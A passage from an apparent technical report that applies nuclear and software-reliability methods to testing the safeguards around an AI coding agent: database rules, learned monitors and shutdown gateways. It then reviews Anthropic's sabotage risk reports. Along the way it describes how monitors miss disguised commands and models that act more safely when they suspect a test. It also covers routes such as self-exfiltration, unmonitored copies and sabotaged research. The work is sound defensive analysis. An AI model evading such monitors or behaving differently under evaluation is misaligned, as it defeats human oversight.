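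A fail-safe state reduces the number of failures that matter. In the NRC's 2005 draft, a safety valve designed to close when it breaks counts as failed only if it breaks in some other way. Because the company's gateway stops the agent when the monitor stops responding, the remaining dangerous failures are those in which the monitor keeps running but approves a bad command or never receives it.

The mixed-oxide plant's builder also ranked its protections. It preferred a single passive device, then independent and redundant active devices, then a single active device, then supported human actions, and last simple human actions or ordinary process equipment. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, likewise favours simple technology over complex and recommends using different technologies to prevent common-cause failures. For the coding agent, having no connection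 to the backups is closest to a passive feature. A database rule comes next, and a person who approves commands comes last.

Evidence from AI supports ranking people last for reliability, and suggests that the nuclear table gives them too much credit. The table assigns a human action in routine planned work a failure probability of at most 0.01. Anthropic's paid testers, who approved commands one after another, missed about 86% of the dangerous ones, or 86 times that rate. The table's credit does not transfer to them because they had little at stake and because judging an unfamiliar command is harder than following a plant procedure. A second reviewer would add less protection than the company might hope. The NRC does not let operators count verification of someone's action as a separate protection, because the checker is subject to the same influences and likely to be less thorough.

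Finally, the company can cap the credit it gives each type of component until it has better evidence.

| Component | Closest type in the nuclear table | Credit in that table | Cap for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database rule that refuses deletions | Single active device | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Gateway that disconnects the agent | Single active device | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Engineer who approves a batch of changes | Human action in routine work | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.1, and only after a trial with planted errors |
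| Engineer who responds to an alarm | Human action in a rare event | 0.1 to 0.01 | None for deletion, which takes seconds |
| Learned monitor | None | None | 0.1 for the monitor and shutdown together, if tests support it |

The cap for the monitor and shutdown equals the credit the chemical industry gives an ordinary control system, and in that industry stricter obligations begin above that level. Wood explains in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that claiming more than a tenfold risk reduction for a system brings in the functional-safety standards, which require robust design, verification and routine testing, and that there is very little guidance for systems with lower claims.

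The caps also limit what the company can conclude about its permission layer. If the monitor and shutdown miss half of the commands that reach them, the layer needs a failure probability of 0.002, which is near the generous end of the nuclear range for a single active device. The company would have to justify that figure by analyzing every route to the database and testing the layer frequently. The NRC allows operators of new plants to start with conservative scores and relax them as they gain experience, and the company could do the same.

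### The arithmetic of upkeep

Under the 2000 review guide, the minimum management measures are control over changes, regular audits, preventive and corrective maintenance with checks for failure, and enough labelling, training or written procedures for staff to know what the protection is for. The guide's example of a siphon break shows why these measures are needed. This simple fitting stops liquid from flowing backwards through a pipe and needs almost no maintenance. According to the guide, it is most likely to fail because nobody installed it. A database rule can fail in the same way when someone sets up a new database and forgets to apply the rule.

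A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal a failure that would otherwise stay hidden until a demand. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden failure grows with time until a test reveals it. If a failure can begin at any moment between two tests, it lasts half the interval on average, so

average unavailability ≈ silent failures per year × test interval in years ÷ 2

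Suppose the permission layer silently stops working once a year, perhaps because someone has given the agent's account an extra right. The table shows the effect of different test intervals when the agent makes 20 hazardous attempts a year.

| Test interval | Average unavailability | Share of the permission layer's 0.01 | Chance that a hazardous attempt comes before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
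| Monthly | 0.042 | More than four times the limit | 51% |
| Weekly | 0.0096 | 96% | 17% |
| Daily | 0.0014 | 14% | 3% |
| Hourly | 0.00006 | Under 1% | 0.1% |

Weekly tests use nearly all of the allowance, leaving 0.0004 for every other kind of failure, including gaps in the rules. Under the stricter limit of 0.002, even daily tests use more than two thirds of the allowance.

The table includes the last column because the simple formula suits protections that seldom have to act. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. For the permission layer, the result is 1.7 with monthly tests, 0.4 with weekly tests and 0.05 with daily tests, so only daily testing clearly qualifies. With monthly tests, the company would discover about half of the layer's outages because the agent had attempted something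 hazardous during them.

Frequent testing helps only with the failures that the test can reveal. HSE gives the example of a valve that fails 0.016 times a year and gets a full test only every four years. Its average unavailability is 0.032. Moving the valve partway every three months finds some faults earlier and cuts the figure to 0.015. The faults that this partial test cannot find account for 0.014 of that, however often operators run it.

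The same thing can happen to the coding agent. Suppose a daily test catches nine in ten of the permission layer's silent failures, and the rest, such as a forgotten key that gives the agent another route, come to light only in a quarterly audit. Then

average unavailability ≈ 0.9 × 0.0014 + 0.1 × 0.125 ≈ 0.014

which is over the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the failures that the daily test misses. The company would do better to search for stray keys every week than to run the daily test every hour.

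A test also has to check the result that matters. Lay and colleagues describe a plant where operators tested the emergency shutoff valves on a chlorine unloading system every day by pressing the button, but never checked that the valves closed. Corrosion had built up inside them, and when a hose failed, the valves stayed open and a large amount of chlorine escaped beyond the site. A test of the permission layer that only checks the log for a refusal has the same weakness. The company should create a decoy table in the live database, have a test program try to delete it with the agent's credentials, and check that the table is still there.

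To test the monitor and shutdown, the test program has to send a command that the permission layer allows, such as a large overwrite of decoy records. If the permission layer refused the command, the rest of the chain would go untested. After the test, the company checks that the alarm sounded, the connection closed within two seconds and the records are unchanged.

If a component can signal its own failure, the interval hardly matters. One outage a year that staff notice within five minutes makes the component unavailable for about 0.00001 of the time. An eleven-month gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers would give an average unavailability of 0.09 even if it happened only once in ten years.

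None of this makes the monitor better at detecting bad commands. A daily proof test that always sends the same imitation bad command shows that the chain is working, but a monitor that passes the test can still miss a particular disguised overwrite every time. Upkeep can keep the monitor's detection rate from falling, but the company has to establish that rate by other means.

### Controlling changes and retesting after them

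Unlike valves, which fail as they age, software protections more often fail because someone changed something. The figure of one silent failure a year could come from 500 configuration changes a year, of which one on average disables the permission layer. In that case, testing after each change is far more effective than testing on a schedule. If the company's release system runs the decoy test before it accepts a change, most such failures never reach the live system. Scheduled tests are still necessary for changes that nobody announces, such as an expired credential or an update by the cloud provider.

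Change control sets rules for who may alter a relied-on component and what they have to check first. The NRC warns that 30 years of operating history may mean little if the plant changed significantly during that time. Similarly, a monitor's record with one agent may mean little when it is used with another agent. The company has to decide in advance which results each kind of change makes obsolete.

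| Change | What the company can no longer assume | What to check before the agent writes to the live database |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent | The demand rate, the form of hazardous commands, and readable reasoning | Run the agent on the copy; test the monitor on the new model's commands |
| New model, prompt or alarm threshold for the monitor | The detection rate, false-alarm rate and decision time | Repeat the whole set of monitor tests, including the time limit |
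| Edit to the permission rules or policy service | That the rules still cover every live database | Run the decoy test by every route; compare the two lists of databases |
| New database, account or key | That anyone has applied the protections to it | Run the decoy test there; search for other keys that the agent can reach |
| Change to the network, logging or scheduler | That commands and alarms arrive, and that the agent stays stopped | Send an imitation of a bad command through the whole chain |

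The order of retesting and model replacement matters as much as the tests themselves. Suppose the supplier replaces the agent's model three times a year and the company needs two weeks to retest the monitor each time. If the agent keeps its write access during the retests, it works with an unproven monitor for 42 days a year, or 11.5% of the time. A cautious analyst would count the monitor as failing on those days, which alone would exceed the 10% failure allowance for the monitor and shutdown. If the company suspended write access instead, the agent would complete about 23,000 fewer tasks a year. The least disruptive solution is to keep the old model in service until the monitor has passed its tests with the new one, so the company should ask before signing the contract how long the supplier will keep each version available.

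## Reliability arguments from testing

Whenever the supplier replaces the agent's model, the company has to test its monitor again, so it needs to know how many tests are enough. For a learned monitor, the company also has to estimate the failure probability from the tests, because no table of component types lists one.

### The zero-failure rule

If a protection fails on a share *p* of demands, it handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim that the failure probability is below p, the company needs a failure-free run so long that a protection failing at rate p would rarely produce it. Engineers usually take "rarely" to mean at most 5% of the time:

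(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 ÷ p. The permission layer's limit of 0.01 requires 299 failure-free demands, and the limit of 0.001 for all the protections together requires 2,995. Engineers call such a result a claim with 95% confidence, meaning that a protection whose failure probability is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that the protection is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

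At 20 real demands a year, 299 demands take about 15 years and 2,995 take about 150. The monitor and shutdown need only 29 clean demands to support their limit of 0.1, but they face a hazardous command only about once in five years, so 29 would take about 145 years. The company therefore has to simulate the demands. If each test takes a minute, including resetting the system, 2,995 tests take about 50 hours.

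Writing 2,995 independent demands is harder than running them. If the company rewords 30 commands a hundred times each, a monitor that misses one command will probably miss many of its rewordings, so the results are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would provide. Developers' published results have a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero failures and found that one counted repeated attempts at a single task, while others counted challenges with several attempts each. The formula does not apply directly to such counts. A reported failure rate of 0% supports no bound unless the number of tests is also reported.

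The tests also have to consist of hazardous commands. The monitor examines about 80,000 commands a year, of which at most 20 are hazardous. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore stop no hazardous commands but still classify at least 99.97% of all commands correctly.

Many adequate protections would fail a test that allows no failures. To have a 90% chance of passing, a protection needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the test is meant to support. The company expects the monitor and shutdown to miss some commands, so for them it makes more sense to decide in advance how many misses to allow.

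| Misses allowed | Tests needed to claim a failure probability below 0.1 | Chance of passing if the true figure is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |

The company must decide how many misses it will allow before testing starts. If a team fails the test, makes a repair and starts again from zero, it gets another chance to pass by luck. A protection whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes a zero-failure test about once in 20 attempts, so a team that keeps retesting will eventually pass even if its repairs do nothing.

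### The limits of testing

Civil aviation has long required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

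Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took the failure records of six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated their rates of improvement. At those rates, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the reliability target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repairing a program brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it has not is to run the program for a long time again.

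Littlewood and Strigini also consider whether other evidence could supply the confidence that testing cannot. Suppose a development method has produced ultra-reliable software on each of *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it. The chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They conclude that an assessor who wants to make such a claim has to believe it strongly before the test begins, and seldom has the evidence to justify that belief.

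The coding agent's target of about two harmful outcomes per million hours is much easier, and falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. The agent's protections also rarely have to act, and Butler and Finelli make an exception for such systems if engineers can test them quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing to support the aviation claim, compared with over a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second.

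Testing each protection separately appears to require even fewer tests. The company could run 299 clean tests on the permission layer and 29 on the monitor and shutdown, then multiply the two resulting limits on failure probability to get 0.001. Werling and colleagues estimate that testing a car's three sensors separately reduces the data needed about a hundredfold, if the sensors fail independently.

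*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that gives a bound without assuming independence. For two protections that must both fail before harm occurs, the bound is about 3 divided by the total number of clean tests. The company's 328 tests then support a bound of only 0.009, so most of the company's claim would come from assuming independence rather than from the tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

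Unlike the zero-failure rule, Bayesian inference takes into account what the company knew before testing. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it with the test results. If the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, which assessors can rarely defend in every detail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method bases the reliability claim on the least favourable of them.

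*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to self-driving cars. Under the zero-failure rule, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that its cars are as safe as human drivers. With this method, it needs 69 million miles if it can justify 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if it can justify only 10%.

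The same method works for the company's target. Call the prior confidence θ, the ambitious goal ε and the claim p. The least favourable prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Each clean demand favours the better value slightly, and after n of them

odds that the claim is true = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p))^n

These odds have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The numbers below assume a goal of one failure in 10,000 demands and a claim of one in 1,000.

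| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Zero-failure rule, with no prior | 2,995 |

The company therefore needs about 2,000 fewer tests if it has good reasons for confidence, and more tests than the simple rule would suggest if it has doubts. With this prior, it cannot justify a claim of reliability better than the goal, however many tests it runs.

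In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) studied claims about future performance, such as the chance that the next 500 demands all succeed. They compared the conservative method with a standard uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Claim | Clean demands with the uniform prior | Clean demands with the conservative method |
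|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 90% chance that the next 500 succeed | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82% chance that the next 1,000 succeed | 4,602 | 51,882 |

The conservative method kept only three facts from the uniform prior: how much belief lies below one failure in a million demands, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Lowering the second boundary reduced the totals to between 39,000 and 44,000. Both methods assume independent demands and a constant failure probability.

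The tenfold gap arises because the two priors put their weight on different failure probabilities. The uniform prior spreads most of its weight over very high ones, such as one in two, which a few tests can rule out. The least favourable prior puts nearly all of its weight on one value that is slightly too high for the claim. For the claim about 46 demands, that value is about one failure in 4,200, and ruling it out takes a very long test. Although a uniform prior looks neutral, it therefore makes the test seem more informative than it is.

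However, caution does not always require the larger numbers. An assessor who takes these three facts from the uniform prior starts out 99.99% sure that the software fails more than once in 10,000 demands. Someone with real grounds for confidence would not start with that belief, as the figure of 830 shows.

The method also covers teams that repair the system after a failure and restart testing. Following an earlier rule, Salako and Muhammad keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. After one failure, the total for the 46-demand claim rises from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative method.

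### A channel that may be free of faults

For simple parts, analysis is the best source of prior confidence, and it can also replace tests directly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if engineers prove a program correct on all but a share *w* of its inputs, they need about *w* times as many tests as they would without the proof. Suppose the company proves that its permission layer refuses every deletion and export, so that only destructive overwrites, one demand in 100, can get past it. The protections together then meet the target of 0.001 if the monitor and shutdown stop nine in ten of those overwrites. Supporting that claim takes 29 tests without a failure, instead of 2,995.

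The saving depends on the proof being right, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to allow for doubt about the proof. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler, so engineers could argue that its design contains no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system a "possibly perfect" channel.

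Their argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails, whatever the complex channel does.
2. If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. The system therefore fails on at most the share of demands given by

probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

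The complex channel's probability of failure can safely be multiplied by the simple channel's probability of being imperfect. Perfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, so learning that the complex channel failed on a particular demand does not make the simple one more or less likely to be perfect. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels is not safe, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

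Assessors may still have made a mistake that affects both channels, such as misunderstanding what the system must prevent. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for this. In their example, the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, which multiply to one in 100,000. Shared mistakes add another one in 100,000, so the system's total chance of failing on a demand is about two in 100,000.

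For the coding agent, the complex channel is the monitor and shutdown, with a limit of 0.1, and the simple channel is the database rule that refuses deletions. If the company judges that the rule has a one-in-100 chance of containing a gap, the bound for deletions is 0.001, which leaves no margin for mistakes shared by both channels. To create that margin, the company would have to reduce its doubt about the rule, for instance by having a second team check every route to the database.

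The bound is an average over two very different situations, weighted by the company's beliefs. If all 20 yearly demands were deletions, there would be a 99% chance that the rule is perfect and no deletion ever succeeds, and a 1% chance that the rule has a gap and up to two deletions succeed every year.

Assessors are also unsure of both numbers. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, treats this problem. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the most convenient result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident in its figure for the monitor and shutdown and 90% confident in its figure for the rule, it can be 85% confident in the two figures multiplied together.

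A part can support a claim of perfection only if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, and only for a function that a rule fully defines.

| Part | Function it might perform perfectly | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Database rule | Refuse every deletion by the agent | Another key or route within the agent's reach |
| Isolated backups | Keep every stored copy out of the agent's reach | A shared account or network |
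| Gateway | Disconnect the agent when the monitor's signal stops | A second connection that bypasses it |
| Program around the learned monitor | Let no command run without a verdict | An exemption in its settings |
| Learned monitor | None | Its first missed command |

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider perfection unlikely for any machine-learning model in real use, because failures are too easy to find. Two of them had been more hopeful in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), which treated careful training as an attempt to reach perfection apart from errors no model could avoid. The 2023 view fits the coding agent better, since every monitor described so far has missed some commands.

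The claim of perfection also covers the rule as installed. Configuration changes silently disabled the permission layer in the earlier example once a year, so it was not perfect. The company can make the claim only for a fixed version of the rule, the accounts and the routes, and has to check it again after any of them changes. If a test gets a deletion past the rule, the claim no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole channel then needs to be replaced.

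They also advise having the simple channel check directly for safety, rather than check whether the complex channel meets its own requirements. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel had issued the right pumping commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device was measuring the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. For the coding agent, this favours a simple check that customer records still exist, able to stop the agent without confirmation from the monitor or the policy service.

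### Demands that someone chooses

All of these calculations assume that demands are drawn at random, but an attacker, or an agent trying to evade the monitor, chooses them. A monitor that passes 2,995 random tests could still miss one wording every time, and either could use that wording to get past it.

A perfect rule blocks deletions chosen by an attacker as well as random ones. Even if an attacker can always defeat the monitor, the bound for deletions rises only to the probability that the rule has a gap.

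For the monitor itself, the best response is structured adversarial testing, in which skilled testers try to get past it and adapt as they go. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows when such tests are more informative than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team would defeat a weak monitor nine times in ten and a strong one once in ten. If the team fails, the odds that the monitor is weak fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harm observed to shift the odds as much.

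The advantage disappears if the team defeats nearly every monitor. If it succeeds 90% of the time against weak monitors and 85% of the time against strong ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence that the monitor is strong than a single failure in the first case. A high rate of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how useful a testing method is. The company could estimate both rates by first testing the team against a monitor it has deliberately weakened and against the best one it can obtain.

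The company can also apply the zero-failure rule to campaigns. If 29 independent campaigns all fail, it can claim with 95% confidence that such a campaign succeeds less than one time in ten. The claim applies only to attackers with no more skill, time and information than the testers had.

### Simulated and real demands

Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for claims down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, provided that test cases occur with the same probabilities as real demands and the method for judging each result is sound. Deletions are easy to judge soundly because the company can count the records before and after. For overwrites, someone has to establish in advance which changes are legitimate.

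The first condition is harder to meet because the company's logs contain only a few hazardous commands, so nobody knows the real proportions of deletions, overwrites and leaks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the reliability of software differs greatly between users, and that engineers have no general way to convert a result from one setting to another.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the conditions of use as a probability model and drawing random test cases from it, in combination with simulation. This makes explicit how often each condition is assumed to occur, but those assumptions can still be wrong.

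The company can avoid guessing the proportions by testing each kind of command separately. If a protection fails on fewer than one in 100 deletions, one in 100 overwrites and one in 100 exports, it fails on fewer than one in 100 demands in any mixture of the three. To have 95% confidence in all three claims together, the company needs 408 clean tests of each kind, or 1,224 in total, compared with 299 for a known mixture. The remaining risk is that the list omits some kind of hazardous command.

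Records from real use can show whether the simulation is realistic if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that count failures without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The company should log each command with the monitor's version and verdict.

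Another difficulty is that nobody sees what a blocked command would have done. Salako and Muhammad similarly point out that if a car brakes and stays safe, this does not prove that braking was necessary. In both cases, engineers have to work out what would have happened without the intervention. This is easier for a database than for a road, because the company can run the blocked command on a copy of the database.

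### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a database rule, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added it. A company that measures its demand rate in an obvious test environment could therefore get a figure that is too low.

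A test can understate how often a model acts unsafely if the model is more careful when it suspects a test, and the size of this error varies. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and looked for signs of such suspicion in their written reasoning. These signs appeared in 19% of single-turn episodes with a hazardous task and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of the others. If one episode in five showed suspicion, the measured rate of unsafe behavior would be 36% instead of 39%, a small error. Suspicion did not always make a model careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the correct answer might be to refuse, and then carried out the hazardous instruction.

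Those figures count only cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. The evidence therefore does not support a standard correction to the figures.

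More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that strategy and reveal little about what the model does at other times.

The company can instead make the tests harder to recognise and check them against real use. It can insert hazardous commands into recordings of ordinary sessions and pass those recordings to the monitor. The decoy table for its daily test should have an ordinary name, because a monitor might treat a table called "decoy" differently. The company can also compare the rates of frequent events, such as refusals by the permission layer, between the trial and live use. If the agent meets a refusal once in 500 commands during the trial and once in 200 afterwards, the trial was a poor guide to its behaviour. A close match is reassuring evidence about common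 behaviour, but much weaker evidence about rare and serious acts.

### Carrying evidence forward

Zhao, Banks and colleagues list a fixed system and unchanging conditions of use among the assumptions behind most published forms of conservative Bayesian inference. The coding agent's supplier changes both every few months. If the company discarded all its evidence after each change, it would never accumulate much, so it needs rules for which evidence to keep.

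Evidence about the database rule mostly still applies when the agent model is replaced, because the rule does not depend on what sends the command. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest that simple safety systems in cars could similarly keep overall reliability roughly constant while the learned driving software changes. They caution that new driving software also changes which failures the safety systems have to handle. In the same way, a coding agent that finds new routes to the database would change which failures the rule has to handle.

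The company can save the commands it uses to test the monitor and run them again on each new version. Werling and colleagues similarly record the sensor data from their track experiments so that they can feed it to each new version of their software without repeating the drive. But a new agent may produce forms of hazardous command that the saved tests do not contain. A cautious rule is to count every command of a new form as a miss until the company has tested that form. If tests have shown that the monitor and shutdown miss at most 8% of hazardous commands of the old forms, this rule puts them over their 10% limit once new forms make up more than about 2% of hazardous commands.

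Recorded tests also become less informative when engineers use them to adjust the monitor. Once the monitor has been adjusted to catch a particular command, its success on that command is little evidence of how it will handle others. The company should keep some tests hidden from the people who tune the monitor, and replace those tests after each use.

Test results from before a change can still support a reliability claim about the new version. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper cites research on reusing such evidence when assessors can justify believing that the new version is at least as good as the old one. That belief is easier to justify after a small correction to the monitor than after a switch to a different underlying model.

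The same paper describes confidence bootstrapping, in which developers start with limited use and expand it as safe operation accumulates. The company could give a new agent model a tenth of the usual tasks for its first month, or about 1,700. At the assumed rate, it would expect 0.17 hazardous attempts. Even if the permission layer failed completely and only the monitor and shutdown worked, the company would expect about 0.017 harmful outcomes, slightly less than it tolerates in a year. If the new model attempted hazardous actions ten times as often, the company would expect 0.17 harmful outcomes, so it should first run the model on the copy to check its demand rate.

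## What AI developers say they rely on

The company with the coding agent can keep its list of relied-on components in a file that few outsiders will ask to see. Developers of the most capable models run much more powerful agents inside their own companies, and some now publish their reasons for considering these agents safe. How much weight those reasons deserve depends on whether the developer names what it relies on, how early it does so, what evidence it has that those things work, and who else has checked. Most of the available detail comes from several long reports by Anthropic.

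### What Anthropic credits

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It described the report as "not currently load-bearing", because its policy would require such an argument only for models above a capability threshold that Opus 4 had not reached. Anthropic produced the report partly to try out a process of internal and external review before a decision depended on one.

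In the pilot, Anthropic named four things that the conclusion relies on: the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic wrote that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially raise the risk, which is a qualitative version of the removal test. However, only monitoring and security consist of parts that someone could designate, maintain and test. The other three concern the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not rely on.

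Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since made such reports a regular requirement. The first, from February 2026, described eight ways Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe and graded how much Anthropic's main protections reduce the risk from each.

| Route | Evidence that the model would not try | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Strong | Weak |
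| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a long time | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
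| Distorting decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic never rates monitoring "strong" or the evidence about the model's goals "weak". It therefore relied more on the model's good behaviour than on the system around it, and said so. The table has no column for limited capability, but Anthropic says it is central to many of the arguments, because a model that makes clumsy mistakes is easier to audit and catch.

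The February report also lists 13 "load-bearing" claims, each with an example of what would undermine it. This is the closest thing in Anthropic's reports to a list of what the company relies on. It includes claims about protections, such as that ordinary security measures make the model difficult to steal, and claims about the world, such as that no major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions.

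Several of the examples are specific enough to serve the same purpose as the coding-agent company's conditions for reopening its list. One is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Another is a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. But the entry on monitoring gives no detection rate, so a monitor could get much worse without contradicting anything on the list.

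### When the reports appear

Anthropic's reports mostly assess systems that are already running. It released Opus 4 in May 2025 and finished the pilot report five months later. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, when staff were already using the model heavily and a small group of customers had access. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that some of those customers probably had access well before then, since the launch announcement included their testimonials.

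Anthropic's August 2026 report covers a somewhat earlier stage. It includes an unreleased internal model and describes a review before internal deployment, which is a better point for the decision than public release.

Anthropic also sets some requirements before it has the means to meet them. In its recommendations for the whole industry, it first sets the aim that developers should be able to argue strongly that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. It then lists kinds of measures that might support this argument, including restricted access, code review and monitoring. This resembles the concept stage of a nuclear project. The next step would be to choose a particular monitor or permission system, record how much the argument relies on it, and set its design values before building it. Anthropic's grades and load-bearing claims instead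 describe protections it already had.

### How good the evidence is

In February 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitors checked at least 10% of the prompts that most staff sent to its coding agent. At 10%, the monitors would have a one in ten chance of checking a single bad action, but an 88% chance of checking at least one of 20 separate attempts. Anthropic expects that serious sabotage would usually take many steps, and that a handful of clear detections would be enough for the company to restrict the model. This argument for monitoring is much weaker for a single act that nobody can undo. Anthropic counted monitoring as only a weak safeguard against the launch of a hidden, unmonitored copy of the model, partly because one successful launch could be serious.

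Anthropic had tested parts of this monitoring and measured some detection rates, but it had not tested the whole chain from the model's action to the company's response. By the standards of the coding-agent example, it had not done a proof test. It had also made only a modest effort to find out how reliably employees report bad behaviour.

The evidence for the alignment audit, which looks for dangerous goals, comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified the odd behaviour in seven of ten models. In later exercises, Anthropic's methods identified all four models trained to be subtly misaligned and all three trained to sabotage the company openly. Even if those last seven were independent tests of a single method, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that the method misses fewer than about 35% of such models.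 The test models were also weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with stronger models.

The best-quantified protection in the February report is the set of classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had earlier expected that the public would know of a highly effective jailbreak that worked on any question in the field on at most 10% to 20% of days. It counts those days as time when the classifiers are unavailable, and treats periods when they are switched off similarly, but as somewhat worse. By February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months. It was offering up to $45,000 for new jailbreaks, and more than 100 people a month were looking for them. Fixing the ones they found had taken longer than Anthropic hoped.

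Anthropic also ran something close to a proof test, sending identical prompts through each cloud platform to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere. It still took eleven months to discover that the classifiers were off on its human-feedback platforms, because the test covered only known routes and those platforms were missing from the list.

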